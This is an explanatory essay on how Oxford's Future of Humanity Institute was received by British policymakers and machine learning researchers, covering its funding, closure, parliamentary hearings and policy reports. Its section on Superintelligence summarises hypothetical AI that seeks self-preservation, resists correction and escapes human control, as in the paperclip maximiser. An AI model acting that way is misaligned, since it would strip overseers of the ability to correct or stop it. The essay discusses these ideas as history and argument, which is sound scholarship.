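# The Future of Humanity Institute's standing with policymakers and with machine learning researchers

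## The Future of Humanity Institute and its two audiences

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. It focused on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. Its members wrote about engineered pandemics, human enhancement and extraterrestrial life, but they were best known for arguing that artificial intelligence might one day escape human control.

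Policymakers were more receptive to that argument than AI practitioners were. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies, as the journalist Tom Ough (2025) recounts in a chapter on the institute in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. Six years later Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Bostrom's colleague Toby Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked at the institute from 2006 until it closed, recalls in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that AI practitioners doubted "that there was any real science to AI safety", and that FHI staff began attending and publishing at AI conferences partly in response. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. His account is good evidence that the staff felt the scepticism, but weak evidence of how many researchers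 shared it.

### From a three-year grant to closure

FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. His 2005 gift to Oxford of more than £70 million was then the largest in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. Extensions brought FHI's total to £1.3 million by 2012. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, whose leaders wanted research that could answer the question "so what?" and supported policy outreach when it did. Among other funders, the European Union paid for work on the ethics of cognitive enhancement, and the reinsurer Amlin gave £0.9 million for a study of whether insurers that rely on the same imperfect catastrophe models might all fail together.

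AI became the institute's main subject around 2011. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk two years earlier, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. It was a *New York Times* bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. The institute's income also rose sharply. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, and its building didn't have enough desks for them.

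By then, Ough reports, FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it. In 2020 the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising, and a large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent. The AI governance team, the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI's staff blamed the paperwork. One administrator counted 308 emails to get one small, already approved grant into an account they could spend from. But a former senior colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg concedes that its members put too little effort into university politics.

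In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email that contained a racial slur and the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people. The university suspended Bostrom, investigated, and concluded in August that Bostrom was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* treats the affair as the cause of the closure, which fits the dates poorly because the freeze was already two years old. According to Bostrom, whose account Oxford has not contradicted, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The closing statement on the institute's website mentions only "administrative headwinds" and the faculty's decision, late in 2023, not to renew the remaining contracts.

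### Who the "Oxford philosophers" were

Ough found that FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff were easy to label "Oxford philosophers" because they all worked in a philosophy faculty, but the label is often wrong about what they had studied.

Bostrom and Ord can fairly be called philosophers, though both studied other subjects first. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics, preceded by a first degree that included mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, a master's in philosophy and physics, and a thesis in computational neuroscience. Ord took science and arts degrees at Melbourne and then two graduate degrees at Oxford, according to a University of Oxford staff page. Ord's doctorate was in philosophy, and a profile at The Conversation gives theoretical computer science as the other half of Ord's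 background. Both therefore learned some computing or AI as students, but that was in the 1990s and early 2000s, well before the methods behind today's systems came to dominate the field, and neither went on to build learning systems for a living.

Their colleagues came from many fields. Sandberg's doctorate was in computational neuroscience, and part of the job interview was explaining neuroscience to the philosophers on the panel. Stuart Armstrong, one of the first people FHI hired to work on technical AI safety, had written an Oxford thesis in pure geometry, on the holonomy of Cartan geometries, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, has a doctorate in mathematics (Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt*). Allan Dafoe, who arrived in 2017 to lead the governance team, was a scholar of international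 relations. Dafoe's Berkeley dissertation was on deterring terrorism (IGCC's *Allan Dafoe*), and the Oxford Martin School's page *Allan Dafoe* describes him as a Yale professor who studied peace between great powers and taught statistics to doctoral students in political science.

Owain Evans does not fit this grouping. Evans has a doctorate in philosophy from MIT, but ran experiments on language models at FHI and, with two of its research scholars, built a test of the models' truthfulness that Ough says major developers still use. A degree is therefore a poor guide to the work someone did at the institute, though it may still have affected how others saw them. None of these seven people had a doctorate in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. FHI did have members with that training, but their names did not become attached to its central claim.

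### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. If engineers built a machine as good as they are at designing machines, it could improve its own design, the improved version could do the same, and the passage from human level to something far beyond might be short. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so there is no reason to expect the resulting system to be kind. According to the related instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals call for the same means, because a system will usually achieve more of whatever it is after by staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources.

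Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system with the task of raising a paperclip factory's output. If it can improve itself in pursuit of that task, it eventually turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip manufacturing. Nobody in the story is malicious, and the machine does what its goal implies without malfunctioning. By the time people notice that they chose the goal badly, the machine is too capable for them to correct. The practical conclusion is that people have to solve the problem of control before such a machine exists.

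People at FHI disagreed on the important question of whether advanced AI will take the form of a single agent pursuing a goal of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer on the staff, argued in a 2019 report that a superintelligent economy could run on many separate AI services, each doing a limited job, with little need for an agent like the paperclip maximiser. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, also told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than one, though he allowed that the technology might change direction again and make Bostrom's picture look right.

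None of these steps mentions an algorithm or rests on an experiment, so a minister can follow the whole argument without knowing how a neural network learns. But this lack of algorithms and experiments makes the argument awkward for researchers who train neural networks, because it is hard to say which measurement on an existing system would count for or against it.

### How each audience picks whom to hear

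The British parliament and the machine learning conferences both have formal procedures for choosing, and the procedures reward different things.

A select committee is a group of members of the House of Commons or the House of Lords that investigates a subject and publishes recommendations. It opens an inquiry with a public call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. Its staff read the submissions, ask others for suggestions, and propose people to question in person, but the members decide whom to invite. They want witnesses who know the subject and can explain it to non-specialists in an hour or two, and they usually want a range of backgrounds across the inquiry. Nobody referees the submissions, so staff and members rely a good deal on title and institution when judging people they don't know.

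In machine learning, the main conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have the prestige that journals have in most sciences. Authors submit short papers with their names removed. Several reviewers, mostly researchers in the field, score each paper for soundness, originality and importance. The authors reply, and a more senior researcher considers the exchange and recommends a decision. In most years roughly a quarter of papers are accepted. Accepted papers normally present a new method, a theorem or an experiment that beats or explains earlier ones. There was no obvious category for arguments about machines that did not yet exist, and ICML opened a track for position papers only in 2024. Because reviewers could not see that an author worked in philosophy, blind review should in principle have helped outsiders, but only those who submitted the kind of paper reviewers were looking for. Bostrom's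 own papers on AI mostly went elsewhere. The *Curriculum Vitae* lists the main ones in *Minds and Machines*, *AI and Society* and *Global Policy*, whose readers are largely philosophers and scholars of technology and policy.

### What the institute chose not to pursue

This was partly a matter of policy. In his considerations for anyone hoping to start another FHI, Sandberg writes that its members valued insights, good ideas and intellectual honesty, among other things, and played down "the normal academic game, credentials, mainstream acceptance, staying in one's lane, organizational politics". Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, similarly told Ough that the philosophy faculty's currency was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

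The list describes an ideal that FHI did not always follow in practice. In its first years, when money was short, the institute had to look respectable to ordinary academics, and it produced 40 journal papers in under two years. The ideal still matters here, because most of what FHI's members set aside is what a research community uses to decide whether a newcomer's work is worth reading. Someone who works outside their field and cares little about mainstream acceptance may well have better ideas as a result, but will find it harder to get those ideas read by specialists who have never met them. Philosophers as well as computer scientists were hard to win over. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the faculty's own philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

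FHI's members kept their Oxford affiliation, and were reluctant to leave the university even when relations with the faculty had soured. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom imagined them as superheroes whose "spandex costumes blend in with the scholarly gowns". People outside the university would have noticed mainly the Oxford affiliation. It may have given the institute enough standing with policymakers that it could neglect other credentials, while counting for very little with machine learning researchers.

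The first question is whether that explains why policymakers listened. Other possible explanations are that the argument was easy to follow, that few other people were offering advice on the subject, and that several FHI members had useful things to say about risks other than AI. The second question is whether machine learning researchers were in fact indifferent and, if so, why. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in 2011, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave the keynote at another in 2013, so the institute always had the attention of some leading figures in AI.

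The hardest question is whether success with governments changed what researchers thought of the institute. An invitation from parliament or the UN might have made its members look serious, or it might have made them look like lobbyists who had bypassed the experts, or researchers might not have noticed. If researchers' opinion did shift after 2014, progress in AI could be the cause instead, since it was giving both politicians and researchers new reasons to think about the risks.

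## How the institute reached British ministers, officials and MPs

The Oxford Martin School supplied about 60% of FHI's money between 2005 and 2016 and wanted its institutes to show what their research was for, which gave FHI a practical reason to talk to governments. According to Sandberg, the School's other institutes worked on specific problems while FHI looked for long-term ones. In 2011 the School also started a Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, directed by Bostrom, where Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced the much-quoted estimate that automation might put 47% of jobs at risk.

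### From digital skills to existential risk

Bostrom appeared before a House of Lords committee on 22 July 2014 as director of that programme. The witness list of the Select Committee on Digital Skills (2014) gives only that title, and FHI came up because Bostrom mentioned it when introducing himself.

The committee wanted to know how technology would change British work and society over the next five to fifteen years. Alongside Bostrom, it questioned a manager from a supercomputing centre and a director of the government's innovation agency, who talked about cheaper computing and the spread of digital tools through every industry. In a few sentences, Bostrom said he expected those trends to continue, along with a much less predictable one, progress in machine intelligence. In the short term it would affect how many jobs machines could take over, and in the longer term it might produce computers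 that matched people in general intelligence. Baroness Morgan, who was chairing, then asked how well policymakers understood the changes under way. "To a very small extent, I think," Bostrom answered. Members also asked whether citizens needed a legal right over their personal data, but Bostrom had not made up his mind. Asked why productivity had stalled, he suggested that part of the answer was statistical, because GDP leaves out free services such as search engines.

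The peers wanted a general guide to future technology and mostly got one. The Martin School programme's title probably helped, because it matched an ordinary policy question. There is little sign that anyone came to hear about superintelligence.

The same year, FHI wrote for government about its own subject. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), by Nick Beckstead and six colleagues including Bostrom and Ord, warned that synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and AI could bring new weapons, arms races or billions of accidental deaths within a few decades. Beckstead and Ord covered three of the four technologies again in a chapter for the annual report of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The two texts share some nearly identical wording, and both warn that rapid progress in AI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", a danger that a defence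 official would recognise without believing that AI could escape human control.

The chapter, Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), starts by comparing natural with man-made risks. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 500 per century, their chance of surviving this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2000, or just under 2%, so the risk is probably lower than that. *Homo erectus* lasted some 18,000 centuries, and the same reasoning gives a limit nearer 1 in 5,000. (Beckstead and Ord put the survival chance in that case below 2% too. It is about 2.7%, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Dangerous technologies have no such record. Nuclear weapons had existed for less than a century, and John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in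 three and even.

Beckstead and Ord were cautious about AI, and told officials that AI researchers disagreed about the danger. They cited a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller in which the typical respondent gave an 8% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 researchers Bostrom and Müller approached had replied, and Beckstead and Ord warned against taking the figures at face value. They also cited a 2009 panel of about 20 leading AI researchers, who were sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. Beckstead and Ord complained that the panel had given no reasons for its scepticism and had included nobody who was worried. They concluded that officials could not rule the risk out and should include it when scanning for future threats.

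They also wrote that AI researchers were experts in building AI systems, not in forecasting how those systems would affect society. The point is reasonable, and it removes an obvious objection to hearing from philosophers on the subject. But it was unlikely to win over any machine learning researchers who read the government volume on innovation and risk in which it appeared.

The volume identified Beckstead and Ord only as members of the University of Oxford, although the Future of Humanity Institute announced the chapter as the work of its own researchers. Like the other contributors, they were unpaid, and the editors stated at the front that the views in the volume were not government policy. By the end of 2014, the chief scientist had therefore officially circulated the institute's argument without accepting it.

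### A parliamentary meeting with critics on the panel

FHI then joined three other groups in sending written evidence to the inquiry that led to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), and Bostrom appeared before a Lords committee on AI in 2017. On 19 July 2017, he appeared before parliamentarians at a less formal meeting, alongside people who thought the central argument was wrong. Two all-party parliamentary groups, one on future generations and one on AI, hosted the meeting. Such groups are informal gatherings of MPs and peers, without a select committee's powers. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, a member of the Lords and a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), chaired the meeting.

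*Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the APPG for Future Generations' record of the evening, lists the speakers in order. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former White House deputy chief technology officer, expected AI to stay "narrow", with separate systems for separate tasks and no sudden leap in ability. General-purpose models have since made that forecast outdated, but his advice did not depend entirely on it. He told politicians to worry about people making systems too complex to keep track of, using machines to attack each other, and building surveillance tools. Joanna Bryson, who taught AI at the University of Bath, did not share his view that AI would stay narrow, but she also thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, because computation takes time, space and energy. She was more concerned about inequality, and wanted companies to stay legally responsible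 for what they built.

Bostrom spoke next at the 2017 Westminster meeting and said there was a real chance of general AI within a few decades. As evidence he pointed to deep learning, in which a system learns from raw data instead of following rules people have written for each part of a problem. He argued that even people who thought general AI unlikely should prepare for three problems: keeping it under human control, preventing an arms race between countries or companies, and recognising when digital minds might deserve moral protection. Shahar Avin of CSER spoke last and listed what governments could try to control: algorithms, hardware, data or skilled people. He said hardware would be far easier to control than algorithms.

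Two AI specialists had therefore disputed Bostrom's scenario before he described it. Bryson (2018) later posted a statement that seems to come from this meeting, saying that Bostrom "was gifted the slot after mine" and that she would have corrected two things in the talk. The parliamentarians heard experts disagree, which doesn't fit the idea that FHI got a hearing only when nobody was there to contradict it. It is unknown how many of them Bostrom convinced.

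### What Covid-19 changed

Until 2020 FHI had asked officials to consider disasters that seemed remote. Britain's most recent National Risk Register had estimated that an emerging infectious disease, other than influenza, might kill up to 100 people, and the national plan for a flu pandemic did not provide for a lockdown. Sandberg says that Covid-19 made global risks far more vivid to decision-makers, and that earlier work had shown FHI to be a useful partner. He is not neutral on the second point, but FHI's work during the pandemic gives it some support. Its researchers set up an Epidemic Forecasting Project that supplied analysis to officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day, and Jan Brauner and colleagues published an influential comparison in *Science* of how well measures such as school closures had worked.

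Ord's book *The Precipice* had its launch event on 6 March 2020, about two weeks before the first British lockdown. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The pandemic confirmed the complaint that governments prepare for the last disaster and neglect the next one, but it did not confirm Ord's estimate. He had put the existential risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims.

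Ord turned that complaint into an administrative plan. *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to a new Lords committee on risk planning, borrowed a structure common in industry. Eight small units inside departments would look after particular risks, a senior official would hold the departments to account, and an independent institute would check the work of both. The evidence opened with a one-page summary, and its annexes gave costs down to that of a single civil servant, with a total of £8.26 million a year. Ord also passed on an offer from people in the field to look for philanthropic money, perhaps £5 million, and to suggest staff, since about 20 suitable people had said they were interested.

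In that version, the senior official was a Deputy National Security Adviser. When the Future of Humanity Institute (2021) published the plan as a working paper, the post had become Chief Risk Officer.

### *Future Proof*

The plan reached a wider audience through Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther's *Future Proof* (June 2021). Angus Mercer, a former policy adviser in the Department for International Development, and Sophie Dannreuther, a former consultant in the Cabinet Office, ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that published the report. Three FHI researchers, Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, contributed the section on biological threats. The AI section came from Markus Anderljung of FHI, Jess Whittlestone of CSER, and Jade Leung, a former member of FHI's governance team who had moved to OpenAI. Nelson and Leung also sat on the think tank's board, so people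 from FHI had helped to run the organisation that was promoting its ideas.

Ord and colleagues wrote their report for people preparing a government budget. They marked each subject red, amber or green according to how much attention it was getting, listed actions for the next twelve months and priced most of them. They wanted one body in charge of biological threats, a £3 million prize for software that could identify unknown pathogens from a patient's sample, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They repeated Ord's three lines of defence for risk management. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) treated the creation of that post as the report's most important proposal.

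They mentioned the possibility of human-level AI at odds with human aims, and called it an extreme risk, but their five main requests on AI dealt with nearer things:

- a government capacity to monitor progress in AI, at £600,000 a year;
- a scheme to place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service, at £1.5 million a year;
- a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons;
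- regular stress-testing of AI and other computer systems, at £200,000 a year;
- a new Ministry of Defence definition of lethal autonomous weapons, because the existing one demanded almost human intelligence and so applied to nothing under development.

Their largest request, under research funding, was £35 million a year for free computing power for people working on AI safety or other socially useful applications. A minister could have agreed to nearly all of their requests without deciding whether Bostrom was right about superintelligence.

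Official praise followed within weeks. In the *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, Penny Mordaunt invited the public to contribute to the new strategy. She said the government needed to "follow and understand the work" of bodies such as "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity", on threats that included AI. She got the institute's name slightly wrong, but she committed the government to learning from its work. According to Sandberg's history, Mordaunt spoke favourably of *Future Proof*, but the speech doesn't mention it. The measures she announced, such as a national situation centre and emergency alerts to mobile phones, were not among the report's main proposals.

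In its National AI Strategy, published later in 2021, the government said it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. FHI's main concern was this risk, which comes from an AI with broad human-level abilities and aims that conflict with people's. Ord and colleagues had named the forthcoming strategy as a place to deal with extreme risks, so the timing is consistent with their having influenced it. But the timing is weak evidence, because FHI and its allies had been making the same case to officials since 2014.

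FHI also seconded several junior researchers to government to advise on technology policy, according to Sandberg, who gives no names, departments or dates. A secondment might well influence policy more than speaking at a hearing, since the researcher is there when officials draft a document. But without those details, nobody can trace a particular decision to a secondment.

### What the government adopted

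In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in February 2022, Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI colleague who by then ran CSER, reviewed what had happened to the earlier proposals. They welcomed "significant progress" and then made much the same proposals again.

| Proposal | Estimated cost per year | Position in February 2022 |
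|---|---|---|
| One body for biological threats, ideally a national centre | £1 million | The government had not accepted a dedicated centre in March 2021; the three authors still wanted one |
| Chief Risk Officer and three lines of defence | £8.3 million | A Lords committee had recommended the post; by the authors' account, officials were exploring the model |
| Monitoring of AI progress | £600,000 | The authors were still asking for improvement |
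| More AI specialists in government | £1.5 million | The authors were still asking for more |

The government responded most clearly to the proposal for a biosecurity centre, which a joint committee of both Houses had recommended in December 2020. Ord and colleagues report that the government replied in March 2021 that it recognised the need for a lasting approach to biological security and was working out who should be responsible, but it did not accept the centre. *Future Proof*, published three months later, suggested as a compromise that the new UK Health Security Agency might do the job instead.

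The government responded mostly with statements. In its 2021 review of security and foreign policy, it promised to build resilience to unlikely but catastrophic events, and in its AI strategy it recognised the long-term risk. These statements matter because officials can cite them when they ask for money or staff, but they fall well short of the new posts and institutions that FHI and its partners had asked for.

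### What got the institute a hearing

The Oxford name appears often in the record. The chief scientist's volume credited Beckstead and Ord to the university alone, the Digital Skills committee listed Bostrom under Oxford, and Mordaunt put "Oxford" first when she misremembered the institute's name. But there is no comparison with similar advice from a less famous university, and Cambridge researchers seem to have done just as well. When the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) held a session on technology that January, both academic witnesses came from Cambridge centres. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that working at a leading university helped, and even that effect is hard to separate from the fact that most British specialists worked at Oxford or Cambridge.

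There is better evidence that FHI was offering something government lacked. Simon Beard of CSER told the same session that the national security risk assessment considered only the immediate future. In March 2021 ministers were still deciding who should be responsible for biosecurity. Several official bodies dealt with AI by then, including an Office for AI and an AI Council, but Ord and colleagues found very little money going to the full range of dangers that safety researchers worried about. Mordaunt gave much the same reason for following FHI's work, saying that the government's understanding of risk was often limited and that international work on existential risk was "relatively new". No other minister discussed here came as close to explaining why the institute deserved attention. The gap may also help to explain why so little followed, since no official has the job of solving a problem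 that no department is responsible for.

Lord Rees was involved at nearly every stage. He chaired the 2017 meeting, sat on the Lords risk committee and endorsed *Future Proof*. Des Browne, a former defence secretary and visiting researcher at CSER, also sat on the committee and endorsed the report. The committee later recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer, the post that *Future Proof* had proposed. Mordaunt had also given evidence to the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2021) on 16 June, with both peers present, four weeks before praising FHI in public. This is good evidence that FHI's ideas had well-informed supporters close to the decision, but much weaker evidence that those supporters changed anyone's mind, because two peers among a dozen cannot dictate a report and Mordaunt could have heard of the institute in other ways.

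The Chief Risk Officer proposal is also the best evidence that usable documents mattered. It went from Ord's evidence to a working paper and then to *Future Proof*, and the committee's own report recommended the same post. Ord had specified who would do what, in which department and at what cost. Academic ideas usually don't get that far because they lack those details. However, the three lines of defence were already standard practice in finance, and peers with business experience might have thought of them on their own. Clear instructions and a low price were also not enough to secure action from ministers. Monitoring AI progress, at £600,000 a year, was among the cheapest proposals on the list, and Ord was still asking for it eight months later.

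## What two parliamentary hearings asked of the institute's witnesses

Two parliamentary hearings show what politicians wanted from FHI more clearly than its published proposals do, because the politicians could ask its members whatever they liked. Owen Cotton-Barratt appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016, and Nick Bostrom appeared before a House of Lords committee on AI on 10 October 2017. Neither faced many questions about AI escaping human control. Oxford later claimed that both had helped to shape the committees' recommendations, a claim that is better supported for the Commons committee than for the Lords committee.

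### The Commons in May 2016

The May hearing opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. Before Cotton-Barratt spoke, the MPs questioned Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre, the computer scientists Stephen Muggleton and Nick Jennings, and Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK. Graham Stringer, half apologising, asked them whether AI could get out of control as it does in the film "Terminator". Buckingham said this was an awfully long way off, and Muggleton agreed. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by it in their lifetime.

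Cotton-Barratt, who had sat through the previous panel, took questions next, alongside Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. Nicola Blackwood, the chair, asked how close general-purpose intelligent machines were, and he replied with surveys of people who work on AI. On average they gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose the field might be optimistic about it, but said that they knew the technology better than outsiders and that MPs should take their judgement seriously. He was in effect citing AI researchers against the AI researchers on the previous panel, though nobody remarked on it. Blackwood put the 10% figure to Moyes, who said he had no idea, and the discussion moved to weapons.

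Cotton-Barratt answered 20 of the session's 29 questions. Most were about topics probably in that week's news, such as Google's access to patient records at a London hospital, or about state surveillance and whether machines should choose whom to kill. But one MP, Chris Green, asked how to achieve "value alignment" between machines and people's moral codes, using the term without prompting. Cotton-Barratt replied that researchers were still drawing up their agendas for that problem.

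FHI's central concern came up most clearly when Blackwood asked whether it was too early for research into checking what a learning machine will do, or whether too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt said the problem was mostly too few people. With most technologies, he said, it would be too early, because research gets easier as the technology gets closer and people can study working examples. He made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme that it was worth designing ahead. *Superintelligence* reaches the same practical conclusion, but Cotton-Barratt left out the scenario that leads up to it. He described no machine that improves itself or resists correction, and nobody in the session used the word "superintelligence".

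He told legislators that it was too early for definitive answers to many of the long-term questions and that they should not try to write any. But he advised them to check that their rules for near-term systems would still make sense if the systems became far more powerful, because early arrangements tend to last. He also suggested that the government pay for research into AI's eventual effects. He said reasonable people disagreed about whether getting machines to act in people's interests would be easy or hard, but he did not think this entitled anyone to assume it would be easy.

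He also often said "I do not know." He was unsure whether the hospital project involved any AI, and did not know how much work was being done to make existing learning systems easier to check. When Matt Warman asked who should draw up the rules on patient data, Cotton-Barratt said he didn't know enough about governance to recommend a process. These answers did not seem to bother the committee, but another one irritated Stringer. He had asked whether opaque machines would be of limited use in surgery, since a patient cannot question the machine's reasoning before consenting. Cotton-Barratt replied, "It could," and Stringer told him that this was a political answer. Cotton-Barratt then gave a better one, saying that patients might accept an opaque system if the statistics showed it to be safer, but that they would be giving something up, which was a reason to work on systems that can explain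 their decisions.

### The Lords in October 2017

Bostrom's hearing also opened an inquiry. UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (2017) advertised a panel of three academics, followed an hour later by three journalists. Bostrom appeared with Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who was co-chairing a review of AI for the government, and Michael Wooldridge, the head of Oxford's computer science department, who had worked on AI for 25 years. The peers could therefore ask Hall and Wooldridge how the technology worked, and check anything Bostrom said with them.

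According to the transcript in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, began by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". That time frame excluded most of what Bostrom had written about, but he kept to it. He talked about what AI might teach people about the brain, then about better search engines and advertisements, self-driving cars, facial recognition in China, and autonomous weapons. Hall remarked that most of Bostrom's examples were pretty negative.

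On other subjects he was the most restrained of the three. Asked about jobs, he said that offshoring and online retail might displace more workers than AI over ten years, so the government needed a general labour policy rather than one aimed at AI. Wooldridge, by contrast, made a bold short-term forecast, saying that driverless vehicles on British motorways within five years were "entirely plausible".

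Wooldridge had written in his evidence that there had been essentially no progress towards general AI, and Viscount Ridley asked him to explain. Wooldridge described general AI as the dream of conscious machines that could hold conversations like the one they were having. He said it was "not in sight at the moment", though not impossible. Bostrom did not challenge this. He had already said it was an open question how far researchers would get in ten years on reasoning, common sense and real understanding of language. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, so Wooldridge's judgement no longer holds for conversation. Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question, and FHI never argued that a machine would have to be conscious to be dangerous.

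Lord Giddens, a sociologist, then raised the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows rules for arranging Chinese symbols and so produces sensible replies without understanding them. Giddens could not see how AI would ever get past that to real meaning. Wooldridge suggested that Bostrom would have something to say, and Bostrom, though a philosopher, answered in terms of engineering. In older AI systems, he said, the letter A might stand for "apple", but the computer could not have recognised an apple. Newer systems learned what apples look like from large numbers of pictures, and a robot could connect that knowledge to the movements needed to handle one. This doesn't settle Searle's question of whether any amount of such processing adds up to understanding, but Bostrom clearly explained what had changed in machine learning.

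Wooldridge opposed a general AI law and preferred to look at particular areas such as healthcare and data protection. Bostrom agreed when asked. He added that his impression from machine learning conferences was that many researchers wanted their work to do good but were unclear what that required. He said it might not be too early to commit to the idea that the "transition to the machine intelligence era" should benefit all of humanity rather than one company or country, but stressed that he was not proposing a law for next year. These remarks were as close as he came to the subject of his book. No peer followed them up, and nobody in either hearing mentioned superintelligence by name.

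In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, an article for his department's magazine, Wooldridge recalls wanting to be enthusiastic but measured at the hearing, and "to dispel some of the crazier ideas circulating". He doesn't say whose ideas those were, but he mentions dire predictions in the press from high-profile commentators, and he saw "no path" to conscious machines. Some newspapers then reported him as an uncritical supporter of AI, which he thought unfair. The committee's questions did not lead to an argument between him and Bostrom about the long-term future.

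### What members did with the answers

Politeness makes it hard to tell from a transcript what impressed anyone. What members asked next, and what they later quoted, is better evidence.

Both committees asked about a wide range of subjects. In an hour the peers put eight numbered questions to three people, which left each witness about two and a half minutes per question before any follow-ups. The subjects included education, employment, health records, ethics and relations with China, so a witness who would speak only about existential risk would have had little to say. When Baroness Grender asked whether the NHS was in danger of selling its data too cheaply, Bostrom answered first and usefully distinguished between two uses of the records. He said they might soon lose their value for training an algorithm once, because other countries were releasing similar records, but would keep their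 value for giving continuing advice to particular British patients, and the NHS could bargain on that basis. The question was some way from his own field, and neither computer scientist added to his answer.

The committee also welcomed comparisons between countries. When asked whether the government was doing enough, Bostrom described Canada. American companies had hired away its leading academics, and it had responded with a national AI strategy worth 125 million Canadian dollars. Two governments and about 30 companies had then put a further 170 million into the Vector Institute, a research centre. Ridley immediately asked how Britain compared. Bostrom said that he did not know everything Britain was doing, but that apart from DeepMind it risked losing its lead. He mentioned Canada again in his closing remarks. Ridley already knew Bostrom, and had told the committee that he had been flown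 to Mexico the year before to debate with him.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted Cotton-Barratt on four points in the ethics chapter of its report: that nobody really knew how a machine had beaten the best human player at Go, that AI systems should be able to account for their decisions, that AI in healthcare had both benefits and drawbacks for privacy, and that Britain led the world in thinking about such questions. None of these quotations concerns human-level AI. At the hearing he had credited the remark about Go to an earlier panellist and the call for more transparency to Muggleton. The committee quoted him anyway, which suggests that MPs saw no great difference in authority between an FHI researcher and a professor of computer science on matters of general principle. For the technical state of the art it turned to others, including Michael Osborne, an Oxford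 machine learning specialist who testified in June.

The committee's report mentioned one piece of FHI's technical work without naming the institute. It noted that DeepMind was working with "academics at the University of Oxford" on a way to interrupt AI systems safely. Stuart Armstrong of FHI was the Oxford academic on the paper about this work.

### Did Cotton-Barratt's testimony lead to the call for an AI commission?

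British universities write impact case studies to claim effects of their research outside academia. A national assessment grades the case studies, and the grades influence how much public money each university receives. *AI* is the case study about FHI that the University of Oxford's philosophers submitted for the 2021 assessment. Oxford had roughly 750 words to describe the impact and a strong incentive to describe it generously.

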